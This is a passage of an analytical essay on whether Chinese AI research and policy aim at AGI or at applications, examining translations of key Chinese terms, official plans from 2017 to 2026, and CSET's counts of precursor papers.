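# Whether Chinese AI research aims at AGI or at applications, and what this means for safety work

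## What "AGI", "applications" and "orientation" mean here

Chinese and American organisations build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many Western analysts hold that American laboratories are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most of the mental work people do, while China wants useful products for its factories, hospitals and government offices. Other analysts reply that Chinese companies and state institutes want AGI too, but pursue it by different routes and describe it in different words. The dispute matters for AI safety because developers who expect to build a machine as capable as a person have more reason to study how people might lose control of it than developers of products such as inspection cameras for car plants.

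Much of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, but researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected several. One requires the ability to learn any intellectual task a human can, while another requires only "the same rough sort" of general intelligence. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at human skill in "most or all tasks". Two people could disagree about whether the same system is AGI if one requires "most" tasks and the other requires "all". Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field.

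An application is a use of AI for a particular job, such as reading X-rays or routing parcels. Diffusion is the spread of existing AI through industry, public services and daily life, and much of it can rely on technology invented in other countries. Applications and AGI research can overlap. When Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022, businesses were already using GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI, for customer service, and OpenAI's researchers could regard the same model as a step towards AGI.

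Orientation, finally, is what a research community is trying to achieve, as distinct from what it is able to achieve.

### One Chinese term, two translations

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), in which *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose" and *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". Because *tongyong* describes "artificial intelligence" as a whole, the plain reading is AI of general use, whereas the English phrase puts "general" next to "intelligence" and so suggests the human mind. Hannas and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that writers mostly use the term for broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability, equal it or surpass it. CSET's translators likewise chose "general purpose AI" in their English version of Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an interview with the computer scientist who directs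 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), and explained in a note that Chinese authors do not usually mean AI that resembles human cognition.

That note doesn't fit Zhu well. In the interview he requires three things of general AI: it must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions from its own values instead of being driven passively by data. These requirements go well beyond a versatile chatbot. The rule of thumb may be wrong for the writers who matter most to the question, even if it is right for most Chinese writers.

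The translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng* can change the meaning of a policy statement. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Communist Party's council of 24 senior officials, called for attention to developing it and preventing risks. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the term as "AGI". *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, used "AGI" in its headline and "general artificial intelligence" in its translation. If the term means AGI, China's leaders had endorsed the pursuit of a machine as capable as people and acknowledged its dangers, but if it means general-purpose AI, they wanted Chinese versions of ChatGPT and rules for them.

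The sentence alone doesn't show which reading is correct. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide looked at what the Beijing city government did in the following weeks. Most of its measures concerned computing power and training data for large models, which fits the modest reading, though the city also wanted research on reasoning, on software that acts on its own, and on alternative ways to build general systems. Heide also found a definition in the state-run *Economic Daily* that requires "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is somewhere between the two translations.

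This confusion persisted in 2026, when a contributor to the web forum LessWrong read a clause about exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* as a commitment to AGI and titled the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. A commenter replied that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation, and another participant pointed out that a five-year plan commits state resources whatever the goal is called.

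### *Anquan*: safety and security

A second Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), causes similar trouble because it covers both "safety" and "security". A text on AI *anquan* may be about a model that escapes human control, a stolen database or a chatbot that says something the Party forbids. In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took it as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers think alike about catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese political language, disagreed. He pointed to a standard from China's internet regulator that lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to the standard, and Colville inferred that the pledge uses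 *anquan* in the same sense.

That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a company can help to write censorship rules and also worry about dangerous models. But the episode does show the need for two separate terms. Content safety is work to stop a model from producing output that is illegal, harmful or politically forbidden. Frontier safety research deals with severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of control, deception and help with weapons. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) Chinese officials sometimes put both under one heading. The Beijing measures that Heide described call for security assessments of models that can sway public opinion, and in the same part encourage work on "intent alignment", the problem of getting a model to do what people actually want. Simply counting documents about AI *anquan* will therefore mix the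 two.

### Who "China" is, and who "America" is

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone who wonders how seriously China takes AGI to ask what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". The second question gets too little attention. At least six kinds of actor are involved, each with a rough American counterpart.

| Actor | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| National leadership | Xi Jinping, the Politburo, the State Council | President, Congress |
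| Ministries and local governments | Science and industry ministries; Beijing, Shanghai | Federal departments; state governments |
| State-backed institutes | BIGAI, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | National laboratories (a loose match) |
| Universities | Peking, Tsinghua | Stanford, MIT |
| Large technology firms | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
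| Start-ups and younger AI companies | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | Anthropic, OpenAI |

Their aims may differ. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an Oxford study of the 2017 national AI plan, Ding (2018) treated the idea of a monolithic, top-down Chinese strategy as a myth. He described ministries competing for authority, so a ministry's AI document is partly an attempt to gain it. The 2017 plan placed the implementation office under the science ministry and left out the other agencies that already had a mandate for AI. The industry ministry issued its own three-year plan that December, and by the time the implementation office opened, 15 offices had a part in it.

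In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Helen Toner of CSET noted in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* that the official summary doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Yet only days earlier, the Shanghai authorities had issued a notice devoted to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, with brain-inspired AI and embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine) among its branches. An analyst could therefore find a country interested in applications or one interested in general AI, depending on whether they pick the Politburo summary or the Shanghai notice.

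Companies don't use the term "AGI" uniformly either. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a newsletter article, reports that Chinese firms often have no shared internal definition, so an executive's remarks about AGI may be only personal opinion. Outside the laboratories, the term is used even more loosely. Qian studied "Way to AGI", a Chinese online guide with over two million visitors, and found mostly advice on how to build and sell simple chatbots. Qian counted three sources explicitly about AGI among the 129 foreign information sources the guide recommends.

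As in China, most American organisations that work with AI are applying it, including banks, hospitals and software firms. Wu, Wang and Pan (2017), in *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?*, observed that companies with one specific application made up the largest group in the field, and that Facebook and Google were putting machine learning into products just as Baidu was. A fair comparison between the countries would put OpenAI beside DeepSeek, and a Chinese hospital's software beside an American hospital's. The familiar contrast instead tends to compare two or three San Francisco laboratories with the entire Chinese economy.

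Zhu also rejects the contrast. In the television interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, he complained that the media show America reaching for the stars while China merely adds AI to things. He thinks most people at companies who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the word to raise money. He directs a state-backed institute with "general artificial intelligence" in its name, so he is not a neutral judge, but his warning applies to speakers in both countries.

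### Where the claim came from

An early version of the claim came from Chinese scientists, who meant it as encouragement. Wu, Wang and Pan, all at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote in 2017 that China was still a follower in AI science but strong in AI engineering because it was good at putting Western theory into practice. Their own survey does not quite fit that description, since it begins with brain simulation and efforts to win up to $1 billion in state backing for a "China Brain" project, work that is far from consumer products.

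Ding made the claim more carefully in March 2018, writing that Chinese academics and companies "tend to research applications of pre-existing AI technology". He left open whether they would take up more ambitious work. This tendency could not show whether they wanted AGI, because it would be equally expected if they wanted it but could not yet try. According to figures in his report, China had about 39,200 AI experts against 78,700 in the United States, and 4% of world semiconductor production against 50%. His index of AI potential gave China 17 points and the United States 33. A laboratory with few experienced researchers and imported chips will probably do applied work whatever its director's goals.

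The version that reached the public came from Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China turned venture capitalist, who published *AI Superpowers* that September. According to a review in Fortune (2018), Lee argued that AI was passing from an "Age of Discovery", which favours brilliant researchers, to an "Age of Implementation", which favours those with capable engineers, keen entrepreneurs and plenty of data. China had all of these. Lee told a conference audience that the race was over "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better" (Fortune, 2018).

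Lee is forecasting who will profit, on the premise that the great discoveries had already been made. That premise has held up poorly, since the large language models that now dominate the field came afterwards. But people still repeat the slogan, and in retelling it is easy to turn "China will win at implementation" into "implementation is what China wants". The second claim would need evidence about China's aims, which Lee's argument does not supply.

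By 2022 Hannas and colleagues were saying that cutting-edge research "historically had not been China's forte" but that the state and companies had been promoting it since 2017. Few non-specialists paid much attention until January 2025, when DeepSeek, a start-up whose founder names AGI as the goal, released its R1 model. R1 came close enough to the best American systems to weaken the explanation that Chinese labs lacked the ability to compete, so people again asked what those labs intended. In August the State Council set out its AI+ initiative, a programme to use AI across the economy, which gave critics of the view that China is pursuing AGI new evidence as well.

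The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from autumn 2025, states that thesis forcefully. It argues that frontier research and diffusion are inseparable pillars of one strategy, with diffusion bringing growth and political legitimacy and frontier research bringing independence from foreign technology. It seems right that a country need not choose between the two, but the evidence for AGI in particular is more mixed. Local programmes, like Shanghai's, do name *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which the article takes to mean AGI even where it translates the words as "general artificial intelligence". Elsewhere it finds AGI where the Chinese text has something weaker. It treats a 2018 speech by Xi as presupposing AGI ambitions, while conceding that he did not use the term. It also counts an industry ministry instruction about "general large models", as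 opposed to models for a single industry, as a sign that AGI had entered industrial policy. And if plans for diffusion are also treated as part of an AGI strategy, it is hard to imagine a Chinese plan that would be evidence against one.

### Kinds of evidence and their biases

Official plans are an unreliable guide to intent because officials write them to mobilise lower levels of government and to include everyone's priorities. A reader with a thesis can therefore usually find a clause that supports it. The translation problem is also most severe in these plans.

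Counting papers avoids the rhetoric but introduces a different bias, because most published papers are routine applied work and companies may keep their best results to themselves. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study of papers from 2018 to 2022, found that most of the relevant publications were routine applications, but it judged China's AGI claims genuine because of a substantial minority that were not. Someone else could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data. Research programmes are better evidence of what people are attempting, though scientists everywhere describe their projects in terms their funders like.

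Statements by researchers and company heads are the most direct evidence of their aims, but also the easiest to fake, because the speakers have reason to please investors, officials and recruits. Surveys reduce the pressure to please these audiences, but their results depend on who was asked and who answered. Spending is harder to fake, though it reflects what people can buy as well as what they want. Beijing's city government was already calling its need for computing power "urgent" in 2023, and a laboratory that cannot get enough chips may look more focused on applications than it wants to be.

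In risk policy, *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and a written rule is little evidence of how it is enforced. Tests and audits measure what a model does or what a company discloses on a particular date. They can underrate a company that does careful safety work but publishes none of it, and overrate one that has learned what testers look for.

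## What official plans ask of AI research

Arguments about what Beijing wants from AI rely mostly on five texts that China's central leadership issued between 2017 and 2026. Three of them use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

| Text | Mention of *tongyong rengong zhineng* | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|
| State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | Once, in a list of research topics | Size of the AI industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
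| Politburo meeting on the economy, April 2023 | One clause | None for AI |
| Politburo study session on AI, April 2025 | None | None |
| State Council's AI+ opinions, August 2025 | None | Use of AI devices and agents in 2027 and 2030 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | One clause | None for general AI |

Some analysts think these texts show that Beijing mainly wants people and industries to use AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's industrial policy, contrasts Washington's talk of a "race to AGI" with discussion in Beijing, which is "less abstract" and concerns economic and industrial uses. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), a commentary, describes Chinese developers as competing over efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. It attributes this partly to a shortage of chips and partly to government policy.

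The other group sees a continuous pursuit of AGI. Matthew Johnson argues this in the October 2025 Jamestown Foundation article. CSET published a milder version of the argument in reply to op-eds by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, who had praised China for applying AI throughout society. CSET agreed that China was ahead in diffusion but insisted that the country had "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI".

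A government can put adoption first and still pay for AGI research, so the two readings conflict only over particular passages, mostly calls for basic research that don't mention AGI.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, wanted the country to keep pace with the world's best AI by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted the core AI industry to be worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, but it set no date for general intelligence.

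The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* occurs once in the Chinese text of the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), in a box listing eight areas of theory for scientists to work on. It appears in the last topic under the first area, "big data intelligence", after topics such as reasoning and decisions with incomplete information. The full phrase is "data-driven *tongyong rengong zhineng* mathematical models and theory". *Tongyong* could describe the intelligence, which would make the topic a theory of general AI, or the models, which would make it a search for mathematics that many kinds of AI can share. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "common AI data models and theories", which would not suggest AGI to an English reader.

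Johnson relies heavily on this phrase. He writes that the plan "defines" the new generation of AI to include it, which is a strong claim to make about one topic among dozens. He also cites a passage about AI with "strong generalization capabilities" and concludes that "generalizable intelligence" was a research target from the beginning. But in machine learning, generalisation means doing well on examples that weren't in the training data, which even a spam filter has to do. Later in the article he says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term, which his own quotation contradicts.

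Another passage in the plan supports his case better, but he doesn't use it. Under the heading of hybrid intelligence, the State Council asked for systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". These systems combine people with machines, so they are not AGI in the usual sense, but the passage suggests that the government wanted more than better factories. The State Council also wanted early work on brain-inspired computing and other basic research that might change the whole field's paradigm.

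Support for the adoption reading is just as easy to find. The third of the plan's four principles calls for officials to "remain oriented toward application" and to let companies take the lead in choosing technical routes. Xi reused this 2017 phrase when he called for an orientation towards applications in 2025. The first principle calls for "transformational and disruptive breakthroughs" in theory, methods, tools and systems, and the State Council didn't rank the two goals.

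That vagueness lets each ministry write its own plan around the part of the State Council's broad aims that suits its work. The three-year plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划* (2017), focuses on merging information technology with manufacturing and aims to turn the new generation of AI into industrial products. Four months later, the Ministry of Education's *高等学校人工智能创新行动计划* (2018) told universities to aim at the frontier of world science, strengthen basic research and produce original results. Both ministries said they were carrying out the State Council's 2017 plan, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes the MIIT plan as one of several "fleshing out" that larger text. A foreign analyst would conclude that China wanted applications after reading only the MIIT plan, but scientific breakthroughs after reading only the Ministry of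 Education's.

### One clause in 2023, and its interpreters

Six years later, the Politburo used the term for the first time, in the published summary of a regular meeting on the economy. The Politburo said China "should attach importance to the development of artificial general intelligence", in the English wording of The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023). It did not define the term.

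On the day of the Politburo meeting, the Chinese brokerage Zheshang Securities published *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), a note on the meeting for investors. The note defines general AI as machines that think like people and do many kinds of work as people do. It then recommends seven markets: smart cars, homes, appliances, buildings, medicine, elder care and education. A brokerage has no authority over what the Politburo meant, but the note shows how easily a Chinese reader could accept the most ambitious definition of general AI and still expect it to lead to applications such as better household appliances.

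A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, the Party's own newspaper, *People's Daily*, provided a more authoritative explanation. It ran an opinion article that referred to the meeting, distinguished specialised AI from *tongyong* AI, meaning systems that can do several different tasks, and described *tongyong* systems as still at an early stage. The Party press often clarifies a major announcement some time after leaders make it, according to the "Skeptic" in a debate staged by ChinaTalk in early 2025, who doubts that China is racing to build AGI.

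This is the best evidence for the modest translation in 2023, because the article tied its definition to the Politburo's sentence. The Believer responds with a February 2025 article in the same newspaper by Gao Wen, who heads the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote of a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI", using an older name for machines with something like human intelligence. But he was giving a scientist's view of the field almost two years later, not explaining the Politburo's sentence. His article shows that the idea was respectable in Party media, but the Believer needs evidence of what the Politburo meant.

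Ministries and provinces adapted the new term to their own purposes. MIIT included it in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, according to ChinaTalk's Skeptic. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced programmes for general AI. Inner Mongolia, which hosts large data centres, held a General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition that drew more than 120 enterprises. Days later, Anhui co-hosted a competition that drew more than 300 project teams, and some winners could receive provincial subsidies if they set up locally.

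Johnson treats these events as local trials of a national AGI policy. But both competitions had "application" in their names, and a province hoping to attract companies has good reason to use the leadership's latest phrase. The Believer notes that some of the local programmes also included brain-inspired AI and models of causal reasoning. The Skeptic replies that their details were mostly about healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving vehicles. On balance, the local evidence shows that officials had begun to spend money in the name of general AI, but that much of it went to things they would probably have wanted anyway.

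Enthusiasm for AGI did not grow steadily after that. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) cites an earlier ChinaTalk account of the annual meeting of China's legislature. In 2023, some delegates cheered for an AGI "moonshot", a single huge national project. By 2024, most of them saw AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on the country's economic situation.

### Two texts of 2025 that leave the term out

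DeepSeek's success in January 2025 earned its founder, Liang Wenfeng, a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, reportedly about the government's annual work report. ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that the report then included the AI+ initiative, which had also been in the previous year's version, along with wider application of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. The Skeptic concludes that if Liang had argued for AGI, he seems not to have succeeded.

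The Politburo took up AI again that April, in its first study session on the subject since 2018. An outside expert leads a discussion at these sessions, and the choice of topic can signal what the leadership thinks important, according to the introduction to *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* by CSIS, an American think tank. This session's expert was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that Zheng expects AGI not only to process data but also to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. Yet the summary that China's leaders issued after the session doesn't mention AGI.

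In the Chinese headline, officials are asked to *tuchu yingyong daoxiang*, literally "give prominence to an application orientation". CSET's translation of the Xinhua summary uses "strongly oriented toward applications". The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), uses "prioritize practical application", which goes further than the Chinese because prioritising applications means putting them ahead of something else.

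The body of the Chinese summary, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, is more balanced than its headline. Xi acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. He said that to get ahead in AI, China must make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and concentrate on advanced chips and basic software. He then cited China's plentiful data, complete industrial system and large market, and asked companies to lead in bringing AI into industry.

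Supporters of the two readings quote different paragraphs of this summary. Rinehart's article, subtitled "Adoption Over AGI", quotes the passages on industry, international cooperation and policy support, but not the one on basic theory. Johnson quotes the passage on basic theory, says Xi gave "equal weight" to frontier breakthroughs and deployment, and calls the session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI.

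Both summaries are slightly off. The headline mentions applications but not basic theory, so "equal weight" overstates the emphasis on theory. But Xi plainly asked for basic research, which Rinehart's excerpts leave out. The paragraph Johnson relies on does not show a tacit endorsement of AGI, because better theory, chips and software would help a country with almost any aim in AI.

It is easy to read too much into small changes of wording. Johnson notes that in 2018 Xi called for "transformative, disruptive" breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems, using the words of the 2017 plan. In 2025 Xi repeated most of the list but dropped the two adjectives. The drafters were more likely shortening a stock phrase than signalling a retreat from ambition.

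The AI+ opinions of August 2025, which are State Council guidance to provincial governments and ministries, are less ambiguous because they set numerical targets. In CSET's English translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) is to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "smart society". The State Council doesn't specify what the percentages are of, but it lists the devices it has in mind, including AI-powered phones, connected cars, household robots and wearables.

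The State Council's 2025 opinions on the "AI+" initiative (*国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见*) mostly cover uses for AI, from crop breeding and elder care to bidding for public contracts. One of the 14 numbered sections concerns the basic capabilities of models. There the State Council supports basic theory, new model architectures and "multi-path technology exploration", which fits CSET's claim that China invests in several technical approaches at once, including brain-inspired and embodied AI as well as large language models. But the State Council doesn't say what this exploration should lead to, and the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, does not occur anywhere in the original text.

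Johnson nevertheless writes that the opinions "again elevated AGI" to the level of long-term planning and "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". He reasons that agents and large models depend on frontier capabilities. Better models do make better agents, but the State Council's benchmark measures how widely people use devices and agents, and officials could meet it with systems well short of human ability. This is the weakest point in the case that central policy has continuously aimed at AGI, because the opinions are the most detailed central text on AI since 2017 and do not include that goal.

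### What changed in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The term AGI returned in March 2026, in the Five-Year Plan. In the English version that Qian quotes, the plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, then directs researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". In the next sentence, it promotes "general-purpose large models" alongside models for particular industries.

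Qian thinks the second sentence settles the translation of the first. In 2017 a reader could safely take *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean general-purpose AI. By 2026 the drafters had a separate term for general-purpose models, *tongyong da moxing*, and listed it next to the older term as a different line of work. If both terms meant systems like ChatGPT, the drafters would be asking researchers to explore a path to something Chinese companies were already selling.

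That argument is strong, and it makes the modest translation harder to defend here than in any earlier text, but it isn't conclusive. In the second sentence, the drafters contrast general-purpose models with industry-specific ones, not with AGI. The pairing also has an earlier source, since MIIT used almost the same words at a meeting in June 2025. Officials often assemble plans from phrases supplied by different ministries, so two terms from two ministries may not reflect a deliberate distinction.

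Qian also argues that scientists interested in AGI have been gaining influence from below, because the plan's list of technologies resembles their public statements. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, for example, had spoken in 2025 about swarms of agents producing collective intelligence. But swarm intelligence was already one of the eight areas of theory in the 2017 plan, so Zhang's speech isn't needed to explain why it appears in 2026. Embodied AI is a better example, because the 2017 plan often mentions robots but doesn't use that term. The wording about exploring paths to general AI may also have come from below, as Beijing's city government asked for work on "exploring new paths toward AGI" (Johnson's translation) in May 2023.

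"Embodied AI" is also the clearest example of a phrase that can be read as aiming at either applications or AGI. Brookings cites its place in the Five-Year Plan as evidence that Beijing is steering companies towards adoption and physical machines. CSET points to leading Chinese scientists who believe embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because a machine in the physical world has endless data to learn from. Qian suspects the state is thinking mainly of low birth rates and a shrinking workforce. All three could be right, since a ministry may fund robots to replace missing workers while the scientists who build them hope to reach AGI.

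The plan still gives AGI little weight. The word "explore" commits nobody to a result, and the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk had defined "AGI-pilled" as the belief that machines able to surpass people at essentially all relevant mental work will probably arrive within years, not decades, and so justify enormous investment. The passage in the Five-Year Plan shows official interest in AGI but no sign of that belief.

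### Leaders who may not be thinking about AGI at all

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offers a third view in *How China Thinks About AI*, an interview with Thompson (2026). He says that Xi regards AI as an "across-the-board enabler" of many industries. Americans, he says, use AGI as the "anchor" for everything they see. When an AI system solves a hard mathematics problem or causes an accident, they ask whether AGI is close. Sheehan says China's leaders look at the same events "without the conclusion in mind".

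In a heading, Thompson compares China's attitude to polytheism, with AI as one of several technologies the state has bet on. Sheehan himself puts it rather differently, saying that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about". Leaders can care intensely about AI without making AGI central to their thinking.

Sheehan's account would explain better than the other two why the term AGI appears in 2023, disappears in both 2025 texts and returns in 2026 as one item in a list of promising technologies. People who had adopted AGI as a secret or gradual goal would perhaps have been more consistent, and people who had rejected it would have had no reason to bring it back. But the account describes how leaders think, which public texts can't confirm. Officials writing instructions for provinces and ministries would list industries whatever Xi privately believed about superintelligence.

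Sheehan's view also applies only to the political leadership. It is compatible with that of Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who says in the same article that Chinese firms are keener on AGI than most analysts believe.

### How much wording can prove

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won its debate, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. ChinaTalk also criticised its own framing of China as a single actor, since some founders dream of AGI while officials look for practical gains.

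The verdict dates from early 2025, before the AI+ opinions and the Five-Year Plan. The opinions would have strengthened the Skeptic's case, and the plan's clause on AGI would have slightly strengthened the Believer's. More importantly, the debate was about whether China was racing, so the Skeptic's win does little to weaken CSET's narrower claim that China is pursuing AGI through several lines of research. China could do that without a deadline or a crash programme.

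Each side in the debate can also easily discount inconvenient statements. When the Skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China won't "engage in unrestrained international competition", the Believer dismisses it as diplomacy. When the Believer quotes the Politburo on general AI, the Skeptic says the leaders probably had chatbots in mind. Both replies are plausible, but people who always explain away contrary statements like this will never have to change their minds.

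The absence of the term "AGI" from a document is particularly weak evidence that the work isn't aimed at AGI. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that interpret the AI+ initiative creatively to justify AGI research. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training. American companies might have advertised this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, but the institute presented it in terms of agents and the state's adoption targets. Official language affects how Chinese scientists describe their work, so an analyst who searches for "AGI" will miss some relevant projects and count some irrelevant ones, such as a provincial business software competition with "general AI" in its title.

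Targets and assigned duties are more informative than a plan's vocabulary, because someone has to answer for them. The State Council provided for annual and mid-term reviews of the 2017 plan, and it put the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, in charge of coordinating AI+. The central texts set numerical targets for the size of the industry and the spread of devices and agents, but none for general intelligence. This is good evidence that Beijing expects its officials to deliver adoption, and it supports RAND's account of priorities. It doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI, since governments seldom set numerical targets for discoveries that nobody yet knows how to make.

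A change of aims would probably show in resources as well as words. ChinaTalk suggested watching for the government or major investors to start concentrating resources radically while also changing their public tone. By March 2026, the change in tone amounted to one clause.

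## What counts of papers and projects show

If someone can tell which papers are about AGI, papers are better evidence of a country's aims than official plans, because they show what researchers did and not just what they were told to work on. *China's Cognitive AI Research* (CSET, 2023) is a thorough attempt to identify such papers in China. It collected 850 papers that researchers at Chinese institutions published between 2018 and 2022 on "precursors" to AGI, meaning technologies that a general system would probably need. Only 61 of them are about AGI in general. Whether Chinese AGI research looks like a broad national effort or a minor academic interest therefore depends on whether an analyst counts all 850 papers or only the 61.

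### How CSET chose its 850 papers

The team first listed "bottlenecks", things that people do easily and AI systems did badly, and sorted them into twelve topics. Some are mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and awareness. Others are methods, such as brain-inspired AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The topics also include specialised chips and robots. An extra category holds the 61 papers that discuss AGI in general, as an abstract or philosophical goal, without working on any of the bottlenecks.

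CSET then searched in Chinese and English through several databases, including the main commercial collection of Chinese journals. After discarding irrelevant results and looking up other papers by the most promising authors, it had 506 papers. It reached 850 by adding work by prominent scientists it already knew about, papers featured on the websites of Chinese AI institutes, and papers from two large AI conferences.

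CSET selected papers by hand, which made sense because no keyword reliably identifies work on AGI. But it acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce its experts' decisions, and some of those decisions matter a great deal. The searches returned an unusually large number of papers on recognising faces, emotions and gaits. CSET excluded most of them because the technology was old and the motive "more political than exploratory". It kept some that used advanced technology, which is part of the reason "pattern recognition learning" is such a large topic in the final collection. A paper on recognising faces could therefore count as routine surveillance or as a step towards AGI, depending on how new its methods were. New methods are evidence of the researchers' skill, but they don't show what the researchers were trying to achieve.

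The search procedure also weakens one of the study's supporting arguments. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues described about 30 Chinese organisations doing advanced AI research, chosen for their standing, achievements, publications and declared intentions. Judging by public statements, 20 of these had an AGI focus. Seventeen of the 20 appeared in the 2023 collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. CSET took this as confirmation that it had picked the right organisations. But its team had specifically looked for papers by scientists it knew from earlier work and for papers on institutes' websites, so those organisations were likely to be well represented anyway.

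CSET also found that the work was concentrated in Beijing, and here its arithmetic needs a correction. It credits five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, or 70% of the collection:

| Institution | Papers |
|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 152 |
| Tsinghua University | 139 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 |
| BIGAI | 39 |

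The figure of 587 is the sum of this column, so it counts a paper with authors at both BIGAI and Peking University twice. Such overlaps must be common, because the collection's 370 Chinese institutions average 3.9 papers each, which comes to about 1,440 entries for 850 papers. The five institutions' true share is therefore well below 70%. Beijing's lead still looks real, since the next institution on CSET's list, Zhejiang University, has 61 papers.

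The number of people involved can also be interpreted in more than one way. The collection has more than 2,000 authors, which CSET regards as a sign of widespread interest in general AI. The team recorded the names of 1,760 of them, usually three per paper, and only 245, about one in seven, appear on two or more papers. The others may be students, or specialists in a neighbouring field who published one relevant paper and moved on. The 32 people with five or more papers are probably a better guide to the size of the committed group, though that count leaves out anyone whose later papers CSET missed.

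### How large a share is AGI research?

The two numbers can serve as a narrow and a broad count of Chinese AGI research. The narrow count, 61, covers papers whose subject is AGI itself. It only approximates the number of papers that state AGI as their aim, because CSET would have filed a paper on memory chips under hardware even if its introduction gave AGI as the goal. The broad count, 850, covers all precursor work and is 14 times the narrow one.

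Choosing that total is harder, because CSET doesn't say how many AI papers Chinese researchers published. It does say that the irrelevant papers it excluded "numbered in the thousands". If it excluded 3,000, its searches would have returned 3,850 papers.

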